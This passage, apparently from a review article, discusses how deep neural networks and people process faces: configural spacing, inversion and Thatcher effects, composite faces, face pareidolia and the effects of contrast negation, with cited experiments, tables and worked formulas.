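Rosemblaum and colleagues also examined how sensitivity develops with training. They trained networks on 64 sets of photographs, ranging from one photograph each of two people to 300 photographs each of 1,000 people. In linear fits across these networks, sensitivity to critical features accounted for 89% of the variation in verification accuracy, and sensitivity to non-critical features for 30%. This result makes it less likely that networks become accurate mainly by learning the kind of spacing in the non-critical set. It does not prove that they recognise people by the critical features, because more training could improve both sensitivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

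### Separating parts from their arrangement

In photographs of faces, parts and spacing are hard to change independently. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, avoided this problem by using patterns of four handwritten letters on a five-by-five grid, each letter standing for a part of a face. They made 24 patterns for each of three tasks. In the local task, every pattern had the same arrangement but a different combination of letters. In the configural task, every pattern had the letters L, R, N and M but in a different arrangement. In the combined task, both the letters and the arrangement differed from pattern to pattern.

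The researchers trained seven networks on 4 to 20 of the patterns and tested them on four new ones. In each test, they gave the network one example of each new pattern, followed by a rotated or shrunken version of one of them. The network's answer was the example with the nearest embedding. With four examples to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The networks did well on the local task. They did less well on the configural task when trained on only four patterns, but soon reached their best performance as the number of training patterns increased.

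The first version of the local task was flawed because a network could learn not only that a pattern contained an M, but also where the M was relative to the other letters. Networks trained on this version did show some ability on the configural task. Jang and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters' positions during training and testing, which left only the letters themselves as a cue. Networks trained on one task then did poorly on the other, but they could still learn either task when trained on it.

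Jang and colleagues then tested whether the networks could recognise a learned arrangement in different letters, using patterns made of letters that had not appeared in any training pattern. (One letter, L, is in both of the paper's lists, but the configural test used only A, C, E and F, which were all new.) Accuracy on the local task dropped sharply, though it stayed above chance, while accuracy on the configural task hardly changed. The networks had learned something about arrangement that did not depend on the particular letters, though this is not the same as holistic processing.

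Networks trained on the combined task could use the letters, the arrangement or both. When the researchers then tested them with only one cue available, they did much better with arrangement than with letters. Jang and colleagues traced this preference through the layers of one network. For each unit, they took the 20 pictures that activated it most and calculated

S = 1 − H / log₂ N

Here N is the number of categories (four), and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the 20 pictures are spread among them. If all 20 belong to one category, H is 0 and S is 1. If they are split equally between two categories, H is 1 and S is 0.5. If they are spread evenly over all four, S is 0. Units in early layers tended to be selective for letters, and units in later layers for arrangement.

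The networks' preference for arrangement may come partly from the materials. Each letter came in 500 handwritten versions, but its position in a pattern was exact, so arrangement was the more consistent cue. When Jang and colleagues added random shifts to the positions, the networks relied on arrangement slightly less but still used it effectively. Shrinking also affects the two cues unequally. At the smallest scale, a letter 20 pixels wide shrinks to 8 pixels and loses much of its detail, while the whole pattern still spans up to 40 pixels.

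The preference for arrangement also depended on a network's design and training. It was stronger in a vision transformer than in a CNN when both had first been trained on ImageNet. It was also stronger in networks trained with an ordinary classification objective than in those trained to place each picture near a typical example of its class. Adding recurrent connections, which let a network process its own output again, made no noticeable difference. These results contrast with Baker and Elder's finding that networks handle the arrangement of object shapes poorly.

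After the letter experiments, Jang and colleagues trained the same seven designs on photographs of up to 350 people, rotated and shrunk in the same ways, and trained others on 350 ImageNet categories. They tested the networks on two sets of five computer-generated faces. In one set, the faces differed in the size of the eyes, the position of the eye corners, and the width and height of the mouth. In the other, they differed in the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The face-trained networks were better at telling apart faces that differed in arrangement than faces that differed in individual features. The ImageNet-trained networks did not show this advantage.

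Each set had only five faces, and the researchers did not match the sizes of the two kinds of change. The ImageNet-trained networks are a useful check on this, because if the differences in arrangement had simply been larger, they might have been easier for those networks too. The two kinds of change also partly overlap, since enlarging an eye narrows the gap between its edge and the nose even if its centre stays still.

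Training on faces was not always enough to produce the preference for arrangement. Networks trained only on upright, full-size faces still favoured arrangement in shrunken faces, but they showed no clear preference in rotated faces, which they recognised poorly in general. This resembles the inversion effect in people. The preference therefore seems to depend both on learning to tell people apart and on the variations in the training pictures. Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained people and CNNs on the same artificial stimuli and drew a related conclusion, that holistic processing arises when a task requires configural information.

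### Whether recognition depends on spacing

Strehle and colleagues measured sensitivity, which does not establish reliance, because whether a movement of the embedding changes the answer depends on its direction as well as its size. For example, a system might have to decide whether a photograph with embedding x shows Anna or Beth, whose stored embeddings a and b have the same length. It chooses Anna if x · (a − b) is positive and Beth if it is negative, so only movement along the direction from a to b affects the choice.

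Suppose each embedding has three numbers, with Anna's at (1, 0, 0), Beth's at (0, 1, 0) and the photograph's at (0.8, 0.3, 0). The system identifies the photograph as Anna. If an alteration changes the photograph's embedding to (0.8, 0.3, 1), the dissimilarity between the old and new versions is 0.35, but the system still identifies it as Anna. If the alteration changes the embedding to (0.5, 0.6, 0) instead, the dissimilarity is only 0.13, but the system identifies it as Beth. In verification, the first alteration could also matter, because it lowers the photograph's similarity to Anna from 0.94 to 0.61, which may be below the system's threshold.

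A test of what a network relies on therefore has to record its answers. *What makes you, you?* (2022) transferred the eyes, nose or mouth of one person to another person's face, then searched a gallery for the closest match. Swapping the nose or mouth made little difference. When the eyes were swapped, three networks identified the person whose face it was less often, by about 25 to 30 percentage points, and more often chose the person who had supplied the eyes. Correct identification therefore depended partly on the eyes. A researcher could test spacing in the same way, by moving the eyes or mouth within a face and counting how often the network still matches it to a second, unaltered photograph of the same person.

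Jang and colleagues come closer than Strehle and colleagues to showing what a network relies on, because they measured correct answers. A network that can tell apart faces differing only in arrangement must be using arrangement. This shows that the network can use arrangement when little else is available, but it doesn't show that the network needs it in ordinary photographs, where hair, eyebrows and eye colour also differ. The patch-based network that Ozturk and colleagues tested did well on ordinary verification tests without the distance between the eyes and the mouth, so those tests evidently do not require it. A network that has this information may still come to rely on it.

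Discover's *We're Good At Recognizing Distorted Faces* describes experiments in which Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues squashed photographs of celebrities. People could easily recognise a face when all of it was squashed vertically, but did much worse when only the eyes, nose and mouth were squashed and the rest of the head stayed the same. Both changes shorten the distance from the eyes to the mouth, but only the second moves those parts relative to the outline of the head. If a face-trained network also failed only on the second, it would be relying on relative positions rather than absolute distances.

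## Combining parts into a whole: inverted, composite and Thatcherised faces

A network can encode where the parts of a face are and still represent each part separately. Strehle and colleagues, who moved eyes and mouths, and Jang and colleagues, who rearranged letters, did not rule this out. Psychologists test whether people combine the parts by altering faces in three ways that keep the eyes, nose and mouth intact. They turn the whole face upside down, join the top half of one face to the bottom half of another, or turn only the eyes and mouth upside down. Researchers have now tried all three on networks.

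### The effects in people

Turning a photograph of a face upside down doesn't change its brightness values or the distances between parts, but it makes the face much harder to recognise. Inversion impairs recognition more for faces than for other objects, which psychologists call the face inversion effect.

Peter Thompson discovered a related illusion with a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. Turning only the eyes and mouth upside down produces a "Thatcherised" face, which looks grotesque when upright but fairly normal when the whole picture is inverted. In *The Role of Configurality in the Thatcher Illusion*, Mestry, Menneer and colleagues (2014) describe the usual explanation, which is that people use the configuration of an upright face but have less access to it in an inverted one, while their perception of single parts suffers much less. They therefore need to see the face upright to notice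 that the eyes and mouth don't fit.

The third effect comes from composite faces. *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception* describes the original experiment, in which Young and colleagues joined the top half of one celebrity's face to the bottom half of another's. People had great difficulty naming the person in the top half. With unfamiliar faces, identical top halves look different when they are joined to different bottom halves, but *Understanding of facial features in face perception* notes that this stops when the halves are misaligned. Of the three effects, this one comes closest to holistic processing in the narrow sense, because the top half looks different even though it has not changed.

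The inversion effect may arise because people see far more upright faces than inverted ones. Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023), in *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms*, tested this by studying Claudio, a man whose head has been bent back since birth so that his face is upside down relative to his body. Most faces he has seen were upright in the room but upside down relative to his own. He should do better with upright faces if only experience matters, and with inverted faces if people have only an evolved mechanism for faces that match the orientation of their own.

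| Task | 22 other adults, upright | 22 other adults, inverted | Claudio, upright | Claudio, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a face in a black-and-white pattern | 89.5% | 57.6% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| Matching a person across views | 82.5% | 63.6% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| Picking the Thatcherised face out of three | 95.8% | 51.0% | 91.5% | 75.0% |

Claudio found and matched upright and inverted faces about equally well, but did better with upright faces on the Thatcher task. Duchaine and colleagues conclude that experience and evolved mechanisms both contribute. The evidence comes from one person, and nobody has a record of the faces he saw while growing up, whereas researchers can choose every image used to train a network.

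### Upside-down faces in networks

Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used VGG-Face, a CNN that had learned to identify 2,622 people. They retrained only its last layer, to identify 30 new people and 30 cups. On new upright photographs, the network was right 67.8% of the time (chance was 1.67%). Turning the test photographs upside down lowered its accuracy for both faces and cups, but much more for faces. The network labelled every upright face as one of the 30 people, but it labelled 83% of the inverted faces as cups.

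The researchers tested AlexNet, an older CNN trained on ImageNet, in the same way. It also did worse on inverted pictures, but the drop was not significantly larger for faces than for cups, and it labelled 99.7% of the inverted faces as people. When they swapped the training, a network with VGG-Face's design trained on ImageNet showed no face-specific loss, while an AlexNet trained on faces did. The effect therefore seems to come from the training rather than the design.

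Tian and colleagues conclude that the face-trained network VGG-Face represents inverted faces as objects. In the first of its three final layers, the average response to inverted faces correlated at 0.66 with the response to cups and at −0.04 with the response to upright faces. But in the last layer, inverted faces were closer to upright faces (0.21) than to cups (−0.05). Cups were also the only non-face objects tested. VGG-Face had learned its features entirely from faces, so cups and inverted faces may have resembled each other only because neither activated those features in the usual way. In the first of the three layers, responses to different cups correlated at 0.94 and responses to different people's inverted faces at 0.84, compared with 0.27 for upright faces. The network was evidently poor at distinguishing one cup, or one inverted face, from another. Testing shoes or random patterns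 as well would show whether inverted faces resemble objects or just fail to resemble faces.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found the inversion effect in CNNs trained to recognise individual people but not in CNNs trained on objects, even when the object-trained networks had also learned to detect faces with the same amount of exposure to them. A network trained to distinguish cars did worse with upside-down cars, so the effect is not specific to faces. Networks trained on inverted faces did better with inverted faces than with upright ones.

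In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham retrained copies of an object-trained network to tell apart 30 people, 30 individual birds, 30 bird species or 30 kinds of object, with the number of images matched. Each network had an inversion effect only for the type of image it was trained on. The effect was about as large for individual birds as for faces, and smaller for species and objects. Learning to tell individuals apart therefore seems to matter more than whether the individuals are human.

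The effect also grows with training. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, trained 1,224 networks on different numbers of upright faces. They measured verification by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random pair of photographs of one person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair showing two people. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

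| Training images | Upright AUC minus inverted AUC |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.001 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.18 |

Most of the growth came from better performance with upright faces, while performance with inverted faces levelled off early. Children show a similar pattern as they grow up. Guy and colleagues claim only that experience is enough to produce the effect in networks, and they accept that people may also have innate predispositions. They cite Claudio's case as support for experience and describe him as better with inverted faces, but his accuracy at finding faces was nearly equal for upright and inverted ones, and his accuracy at matching them was only slightly better when they were inverted. Since he had seen more upright faces, this counts against experience as the whole explanation in people.

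### Configuration or training orientation

These experiments show that a network does best with faces in the orientation it was trained on, but not that it fails on inverted faces because it can no longer use the arrangement of their parts. Turning a face upside down also inverts each part, so a filter that responds to light above dark will respond differently.

If a network only adds up scores for separate patches, moving whole patches does not affect its output. It may well still fail on an inverted face, because inversion turns every patch upside down and can change each score. A network with no information about arrangement could therefore show a large inversion effect.

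In *Visual Expertise Explains Image Inversion Effects*, Gahl, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary CNN to identify 128 people. Its accuracy on inverted faces fell to about 4%, where guessing would give just under 1%. They attribute this to the network's lack of rotation invariance, the ability to recognise a pattern at any angle, and not to a loss of configuration.

Training orientation alone doesn't explain why inversion reduces accuracy more for faces than for objects. Photographs of cups and houses are mostly upright too, yet object-trained networks lose much less accuracy when the pictures are inverted. One likely reason is that naming a kind of object is easier than telling similar people apart. Colour, material and rough outline may be enough to identify a cup, and inversion leaves these fairly intact. Telling similar people apart takes finer detail, which the network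 has learned in only one orientation. That detail could equally be the spacing between parts or the shape of an eyelid.

A researcher could test whether a network relies on the appearance of a face's parts or on their arrangement by inverting each separately. One picture would have upside-down parts in their normal places, and another would have upright parts with the mouth at the top and the eyes at the bottom. A network should do better with the second picture if it relies on the parts' appearance, and with the first if it relies on their arrangement.

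### A rival explanation from the visual cortex

According to Cottrell, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, the parts of an inverted face are not upside down when they reach a person's visual cortex. The explanation depends on how the eye's image maps onto V1, the first visual area of the cortex. To a good approximation, a point at distance r and angle θ from where the person is looking goes to the position

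(log r, θ)

on a flat sheet. Rotating a picture by 180 degrees adds 180 to every θ, which slides the whole pattern along the sheet without turning anything over. An eye on the sheet therefore keeps its orientation. But angles go round in a circle, while the sheet has edges. Whatever slides off one edge reappears at the opposite one, which changes the order of the parts. In the researchers' example, the nose is above the left eye on the sheet when the face is upright, but below the right eye when it is inverted. The parts survive and the configuration does not.

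They tested this by training a CNN on faces transformed in the same way. It still recognised 50% of familiar faces when they were inverted, while a standard CNN was nearly at chance. Inversion reduced accuracy much less for everyday objects, but a version trained to distinguish dogs also did worse with inverted pictures. In Gahl and colleagues' earlier experiments, inversion reduced accuracy by a larger proportion as the number of people the model learned rose from 4 to 128. Training on car models or dog breeds instead of faces led to about the same proportional loss.

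The transformed model is closer to people than a standard CNN is, but the comparison is loose. In Yin's 1969 experiment, people chose between two pictures, while Gahl and colleagues' model chose among 128 identities. The researchers also acknowledge having no direct evidence that their model uses configuration.

Cottrell and colleagues say the account also explains the Thatcher illusion, since people would fail to notice an upside-down eye if it reached the cortex the right way up. However, rotation becomes a shift only when the picture turns around the point where the person is looking. The eyes and mouth of a Thatcherised face each turn around their own centres, so the explanation seems to require people to look directly at each part.

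Ordinary networks have no such map. If the account is right, inversion lowers accuracy in people by disrupting the configuration, but in ordinary networks mainly by turning the parts upside down, so similar drops in accuracy would have different causes.

### Turning over only the eyes and mouth

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, converted the Thatcher illusion into a measurement that works on any network. They took front-facing photographs of 20 people and flipped the eyes and mouth from top to bottom. For each layer of a network, they measured the distance between its responses to the normal and the Thatcherised face, first with both upright (d_upright) and then with both inverted (d_inverted). They combined the two distances as

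Thatcher index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

If the distances are 6 and 4, the index is 0.2. A positive value means the alteration makes more difference in an upright face than in an inverted one, as it does for people. The index is zero for raw pixels, because turning both pictures upside down doesn't change the differences between them.

In VGG-Face, the index rose steadily through the layers and stayed high in the last ones. In VGG-16, which has the same design but was trained on ImageNet, it was positive in some middle and later layers but slightly negative in the final two. VGG-16 with random weights showed no effect. The researchers counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the final layer. By that standard, only one of the five object-trained networks they tested, GoogLeNet, showed the Thatcher effect. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists it among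 the effects that object training produces, which is true only of GoogLeNet or of the intermediate layers of VGG-16.

This index is a better test of whether a network combines parts than plain inversion is, because a network that only adds up patches should score zero. Let f(x) be what an upright eye contributes to the embedding, and f(x′) what the same eye contributes upside down. When both faces are upright, the normal one contains x and the Thatcherised one contains x′, so their embeddings differ by f(x) − f(x′). When both faces are inverted, the normal one contains x′ and the Thatcherised one contains x, so the difference is f(x′) − f(x), which has the same size. The same reasoning applies to the mouth. (Jacob and colleagues flipped the parts instead of rotating them, but the left and right eyes are nearly mirror images, so the index should still be close to zero.)

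A network can still have a positive index without combining the parts of a face. It might give more weight to the upper half of the picture, where the eyes usually are. Changes to the eyes would then affect its output more in an upright face than in an inverted one.

Face-trained networks may also respond less to any change in a face when it is inverted. The similarities that Tian and colleagues measured suggest this, as does *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches*, which reports that inverting faces shrank the distances between different people's faces in its model's last layer. A useful control would be to calculate the same index for an ordinary change, such as swapping in another person's nose. If that index were just as high, the result would show a general weakness with inverted faces rather than anything specific to how the eyes fit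 the face.

### Joining two halves

Akbari and Dobs (2025), in *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, ran the composite test on people and networks. Their 29 volunteers saw one composite face for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, then a second composite, and judged whether the top halves were the same. They also did the task with unfamiliar line patterns that form a strong overall shape. The bottom halves interfered more with their judgments when the halves were aligned, and this effect of alignment was similar for faces and line patterns.

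The researchers then tested three CNNs of the same design, one trained on images of 1,714 people, one on images of 423 kinds of object and one untrained. In each layer, they measured how similar the responses to two composites were, and compared this similarity between aligned and misaligned halves. If a network combines the halves, alignment should make its responses to the two composites less similar.

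| Network | Composite effect for faces | Composite effect for line patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Face-trained | Yes | Yes |
| Object-trained | No | Yes |
| Untrained | No | No |

Inverting the pictures disrupted the effect for faces but not for line patterns. The effect also peaked in later layers for faces than for line patterns. Akbari and Dobs conclude that the networks use different mechanisms to combine the parts of faces and of line patterns, and they conjecture that the brain does too.

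People can judge only the top halves of faces when asked, but the network test compares responses to whole pictures, including the bottom halves. The misaligned pictures are meant to control for this, since they contain the same halves. But misaligned faces are also unusual for a face-trained network, which may respond in much the same way to all of them, as VGG-Face seems to do with inverted faces. Its responses to aligned faces would then be less similar by comparison, which would produce the reported effect even if the bottom half had no influence on how the network represents the top half.

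Work on an older model suggests how such an influence could arise. In *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing*, Tan and Poggio (2016) found that "neural tuning size", roughly how much of a face a unit in their model responds to as a single pattern, could account for the composite effect, the inversion effect and the advantage of seeing a part within a whole face. A unit whose pattern covers both halves of a face will respond differently when either half changes.

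### Tracing the influence of a nose

In a vision transformer, each patch of the picture has its own list of numbers at each layer, so researchers can observe directly whether one part affects how the network represents another. In *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) altered only the nose in pictures of faces and recorded how the lists for the other patches changed. The pixels of the eyes and mouth stayed the same, so any change in their lists had to come from altering the nose.

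An altered nose can shift a face's embedding through the new information in the nose patches and through their influence on the patches around them. The researchers separated the two effects and found that the influence on other patches was enough by itself to shift the identity the embedding represented. This happened in face-trained transformers but not in object-trained ones, and the influence was much weaker when the faces were inverted. The researchers call this process "contextual enrichment" of parts.

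This is the most direct evidence of holistic processing in face-trained networks. The change in the eye patches affected identity only after training on faces, which is more informative than the change itself, because self-attention mixes information between patches in every transformer. The result also links the inversion effect to the combination of parts, at least in transformers, which accuracy scores alone cannot do. The researchers have so far published only a conference abstract, which gives no effect sizes. Their result shows that an altered nose affects how the network represents the rest of the face, but not how often the network would misidentify someone without this influence.

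### Face-like objects

The opposite test keeps the arrangement of a face and replaces its parts. People often see faces in objects, such as a socket with two holes above a slot, and psychologists call this face pareidolia. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used 32 pictures of such objects, 32 of real faces and 32 of similar objects that don't look like faces. They compared five CNNs of the same design with brain recordings from 22 people.

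For each network, the researchers measured how similar its responses to each pair of the 96 pictures were. They compared the results with two ideal patterns, one that groups face-like objects with real faces and one that groups them with other objects. The network trained only to identify people barely matched the first pattern, with a correlation that peaked at 0.12 in the second layer and then declined. Its correlation with the second pattern reached 0.58. A network trained only to recognize kinds of objects matched the first pattern better, with a peak correlation of 0.31.

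In the human recordings, face-like objects resembled real faces most at 165 milliseconds, but from 130 milliseconds onwards they resembled other objects more. The three networks whose training included naming kinds of object matched the recordings better than the other two. Training on identity as well did not improve the match. The correlation peaked at 0.14 for the network trained only on kinds of object and 0.13 for the one trained on both tasks. However, only the network trained on both tasks matched both ideal patterns increasingly well in its later layers while matching the second better from the fifth layer on, which resembles the human result. Its correlations peaked at 0.25 with the first pattern and 0.36 with the second.

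Gupta and Dobs also covered parts of the pictures to find which pixels led each network to classify a face-like object as a face. On a scale from 0 to 1, the "eyes" scored 0.72 and the "mouth" 0.67 in the network trained on both tasks. In the network trained only on people, the "eyes" scored 0.46 for the answer "face" and 0.52 for the answer "object", so they counted no more towards "face" than towards "object". The other three networks relied on the "mouth" but not particularly on the "eyes".

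For the network trained only to identify people, then, a face-like arrangement was not enough to make an object resemble a face. The network may still use arrangement, but it had never been trained on objects, and metal or wood may differ too much from skin for the arrangement to have any effect. The high score for "eyes" in the network trained on both tasks is also ambiguous, because two dark circles might count as evidence for a face wherever they are. Moving the circles below the "mouth" without changing their appearance would show whether their position matters.

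## Negation: what it removes from a face and what it leaves

Unlike scrambling and inversion, negation leaves every part of a face in place, upright and with the same outline, yet it makes faces much harder to recognise. Bruce and Langton (1994), in *The use of pigmentation and shading information*, let 16 students study a list of celebrities' names, then gave them five seconds to name each photograph. The students correctly named 94.6% of the ordinary photographs but only 55.4% of the negatives.

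### What the subtraction changes

On a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness x has this brightness in the negative:

x* = 1 − x

Applying the formula twice restores the original, so a negative contains all the information in the photograph. The difference between any two pixels changes only its sign:

x₁* − x₂* = −(x₁ − x₂)

Negation leaves every edge where it was, so both the first-order and the second-order configuration survive. It also preserves the amount of detail at each scale. Mathematically, any picture is a sum of light and dark waves, from broad ones that separate hair from skin to fine ones that form the eyelashes. Negation swaps their crests and troughs but doesn't change their heights.

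Negation reverses contrast polarity, so shadows become bright, dark hair becomes pale, and the pupils become lighter than the whites of the eyes. In a colour picture, negation applies separately to red, green and blue, so it also reverses the hue. A skin pixel with values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 becomes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which is a dark greenish blue.

Average brightness usually changes too, because an average of m becomes 1 − m. Liu-Shuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization*, avoided this by reflecting each pixel around the average, so that x* = 2m − x. The light a screen gives out is also not proportional to the pixel value. Vuong, Peissig and colleagues (2005), in *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal*, note that simple subtraction therefore produces negatives that are darker than the originals.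 They cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (1999) that gave similar results when the negatives had the same average luminance as the originals.

### The effect on one filter

Let r = Σ wᵢxᵢ be the response of a convolutional filter with weights wᵢ to the pixels xᵢ beneath it. On the negative, the response becomes

r* = Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = Σ wᵢ − r

If the weights add up to zero, r* is −r. Suppose a three-by-three filter has weights of 1 in the top row, 0 in the middle and −1 in the bottom row. If its top row lies on a forehead of brightness 0.7 and its bottom row on an eye region of brightness 0.3, its response is 3 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.2. On the negative, the forehead is at 0.3 and the eye region at 0.7, so the response is −1.2. A unit that passes on only positive values gives 0 instead of 1.2, although the edge is just as strong.

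Some units will stay active. A filter that measures average brightness has weights that add up to 1, so its response might change from 0.6 to 0.4 but would not become negative. Units also usually add a learned constant before cutting off negative values, and a constant above 1.2 would keep the unit in this example active.

Now suppose the network also has the opposite filter, with all the signs swapped. Call the two outputs p and q.

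| Quantity | Ordinary face | Negative face |
|---|---|---|
| p = max(0, r) | 1.2 | 0 |
| q = max(0, −r) | 0 | 1.2 |
| p + q | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| p − q | 1.2 | −1.2 |

A later unit that adds p and q responds equally to both faces, because p + q is the absolute value of r, while one that subtracts q from p preserves the polarity. Training therefore determines whether a network with these two filters ignores polarity or depends on it. In ordinary faces, q is almost always zero at the boundary between forehead and eye, so a network trained only on them gets little training in treating q like p there.

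Real networks learn pairs of nearly opposite filters. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) matched each filter in AlexNet with the one least similar to it. The two were often nearly exact opposites in the first layer, but this pattern weakened in deeper layers.

They also compared ordinary networks with networks that use the absolute value of r, which discards its sign, and networks that keep both p and q for every filter. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the average error was 38.5% for the ordinary network, 37.2% for the one that discarded the sign and 33.8% for the one that kept both. The last network had twice as many weights as each of the other two, but a version with half as many weights as each of those still made fewer errors (36.2%) than the network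 that discarded the sign. Polarity therefore seems to help somewhat in classifying objects, though a network can classify them without much of it.

### Shading

People can partly work out the shape of a face from its shading. Light usually comes from above and leaves surfaces such as the underside of the chin in shadow, but in a negative these surfaces are bright. A viewer who relied on this shading would get the shape wrong, which could explain why negatives are hard to recognise. Bruce and Langton point out that negation also reverses the relative brightness around the edge of the face, which lighting the face from below hardly changes.

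Kemp and colleagues defended this explanation in 1996 by reversing the luminance and hue of colour photographs separately, in an experiment that Vuong and colleagues describe. Reversing luminance alone made faces harder to recognise, but reversing hue alone did not. Kemp and colleagues attributed the difference to shading, because people work out shape from luminance and not from hue. But hair, skin and eyes also differ in luminance, so the result fits an explanation based on their tones just as well.

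Bruce and Langton separated the two by removing the tones. They used a laser to measure people's heads at about 20,000 points and displayed them as smooth surfaces of uniform shade, lit from above. If abnormal shading were the main problem, negatives of these surfaces should also have been hard to recognise. Sixteen people from one university department judged whether the heads of four colleagues and four strangers were familiar. Twelve people later did the same task with photographs. The table gives their performance as d′, where 0 is guessing.

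| Pictures | Upright positive | Upright negative | Inverted positive | Inverted negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform surfaces | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Photographs | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

With uniform surfaces, people recognised fewer of their colleagues in the negatives, but they also mistook fewer strangers for colleagues. They were more inclined to answer "unfamiliar" but no worse at telling the two groups apart. Negation reduced this ability, measured as d′, only for photographs, while inversion reduced it for both photographs and uniform surfaces. In two earlier experiments with the same surfaces, negation had no significant effect, but accuracy fell by about six or seven percentage points in some conditions, so shading may have a small effect.

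Shading may matter more for other judgments. When 16 people judged whether uniform heads were male or female, negation hardly changed their accuracy on upright heads but slowed their responses by 48 milliseconds for male heads and 113 for female ones.

The effect of negation also depends on the direction of the light. *The role of pigmentation in face perception* (Russell, 2005) reviews a 1999 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people matched uniform heads. They did about 10% better with positives than with negatives when the light came from above, about equally well when it came from the front, and better with negatives when it came from below. Abnormal shading can therefore make faces harder to match. However, in another study that Russell cites, abnormally shaded faces remained hard to recognise even when viewers had correct depth information from both eyes, so the problem may be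 the unfamiliar pattern of light and dark rather than a mistaken idea of the face's shape.

### Pigmentation

The second explanation is that negation reverses pigmentation, the researchers' term for the tones of skin, hair, eyebrows and eyes. Bruce and Langton favoured it because the effect largely disappeared when they removed pigmentation. Russell questioned this evidence because a face of one uniform shade lacks the usual dark eyes and lips, and people may need that pattern to process a picture as a face at all. They might have processed the uniform heads differently from the start.

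To avoid this problem, Russell and three colleagues made faces that all had normal-looking colouring. One set varied in shape but had the same average pigmentation, while another varied in pigmentation but had the same average shape. Fourteen people saw a computer-generated face for about 0.3 seconds and, after a short delay, chose which of two faces it was. The faces in a trial were all positive or all negative. Negation significantly lowered accuracy when the faces differed in pigmentation, but not when they differed only in shape. Another 14 people showed the same pattern with altered photographs.

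Differences in shading belonged to the shape set in the first experiment and to the pigmentation set in the second, so shading alone cannot easily explain why the results agreed. But the researchers lit the faces from the front to keep shading differences small, so the experiments only weakly test how much shading can contribute. The correct choice was also always the identical picture, so people could succeed by remembering it without being able to recognise the person in a different photograph.

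Vuong and colleagues compared pigmented and uniform versions of the same heads under the same lighting. Twenty volunteers saw two faces in quick succession and judged whether both faces belonged to the same person. The two pictures had the same or opposite polarity, and differed in size and position. Another 20 volunteers did the task with Greebles, computer-generated objects that share a common arrangement of parts, as faces do.

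| Pictures | Same individual, same polarity | Same individual, opposite polarity | Different individuals, same polarity | Different individuals, opposite polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented faces | 90% | 68% | 77% | 76% |
| Uniform faces | 92% | 76% | 68% | 75% |
| Pigmented Greebles | 94% | 83% | 66% | 75% |
| Uniform Greebles | 94% | 91% | 65% | 60% |

Opposite polarity reduced d′ by 0.84 for pigmented faces and 0.51 for uniform ones. Pigmentation made the effect larger, but a substantial effect remained without it, contrary to what Bruce and Langton had found. Vuong and colleagues suggest that Bruce and Langton's volunteers could compensate because they knew the people and remembered the shapes of their heads better. The tasks also differed, because comparing a positive with a negative requires a person to match representations across the change in polarity, while Russell's volunteers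 could compare two negatives.

A recent experiment also counts against pigmentation as the whole explanation. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, showed people textureless models of one human face and one macaque face from many angles and asked which of the two each picture showed. Reversing the contrast made people worse at this, more so than at telling a textureless camel from a textureless elephant. Marmosets also did worse with contrast-reversed faces. The task involved only two faces of different species, so it doesn't show how much shading contributes to telling people apart.

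### Restoring only the eyes

Most of the light and dark pattern of a face varies with the person and the lighting, but the eye region is nearly always darker than the skin around it. Liu-Shuang and colleagues measured the brightness of the left eye region and left cheek in 700 photographs of people of seven ethnic origins, and found that the eye region was darker in all but a small minority. Gilad, Meng and Sinha (2009), in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*, proposed that people's memory of a face includes this order of brightness, and that negatives are hard to recognise mainly because they reverse it.

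To test the idea, the researchers made "contrast chimeras", which are negative everywhere except in a region around the eyes and eyebrows. Three groups of five people tried to name celebrities from full negatives, chimeras or ordinary eyes on a blank silhouette of the head. The researchers counted only celebrities whom the person could recognise in an ordinary photograph. People recognised 54% of the full negatives, 92% of the chimeras and 13% of the silhouettes with eyes.

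Restoring the eyes improved recognition by more than the identity clues in the eyes alone would explain. If a person had a 54% chance of recognising a face from the negative and an independent 13% chance of recognising it from the eyes, the chance of succeeding by at least one route would be about 60% (1 − 0.46 × 0.87), far below the actual figure. Restoring the mouth instead had no significant effect. In that experiment, people recognised 71% of faces with the mouth restored and 67% of full negatives.

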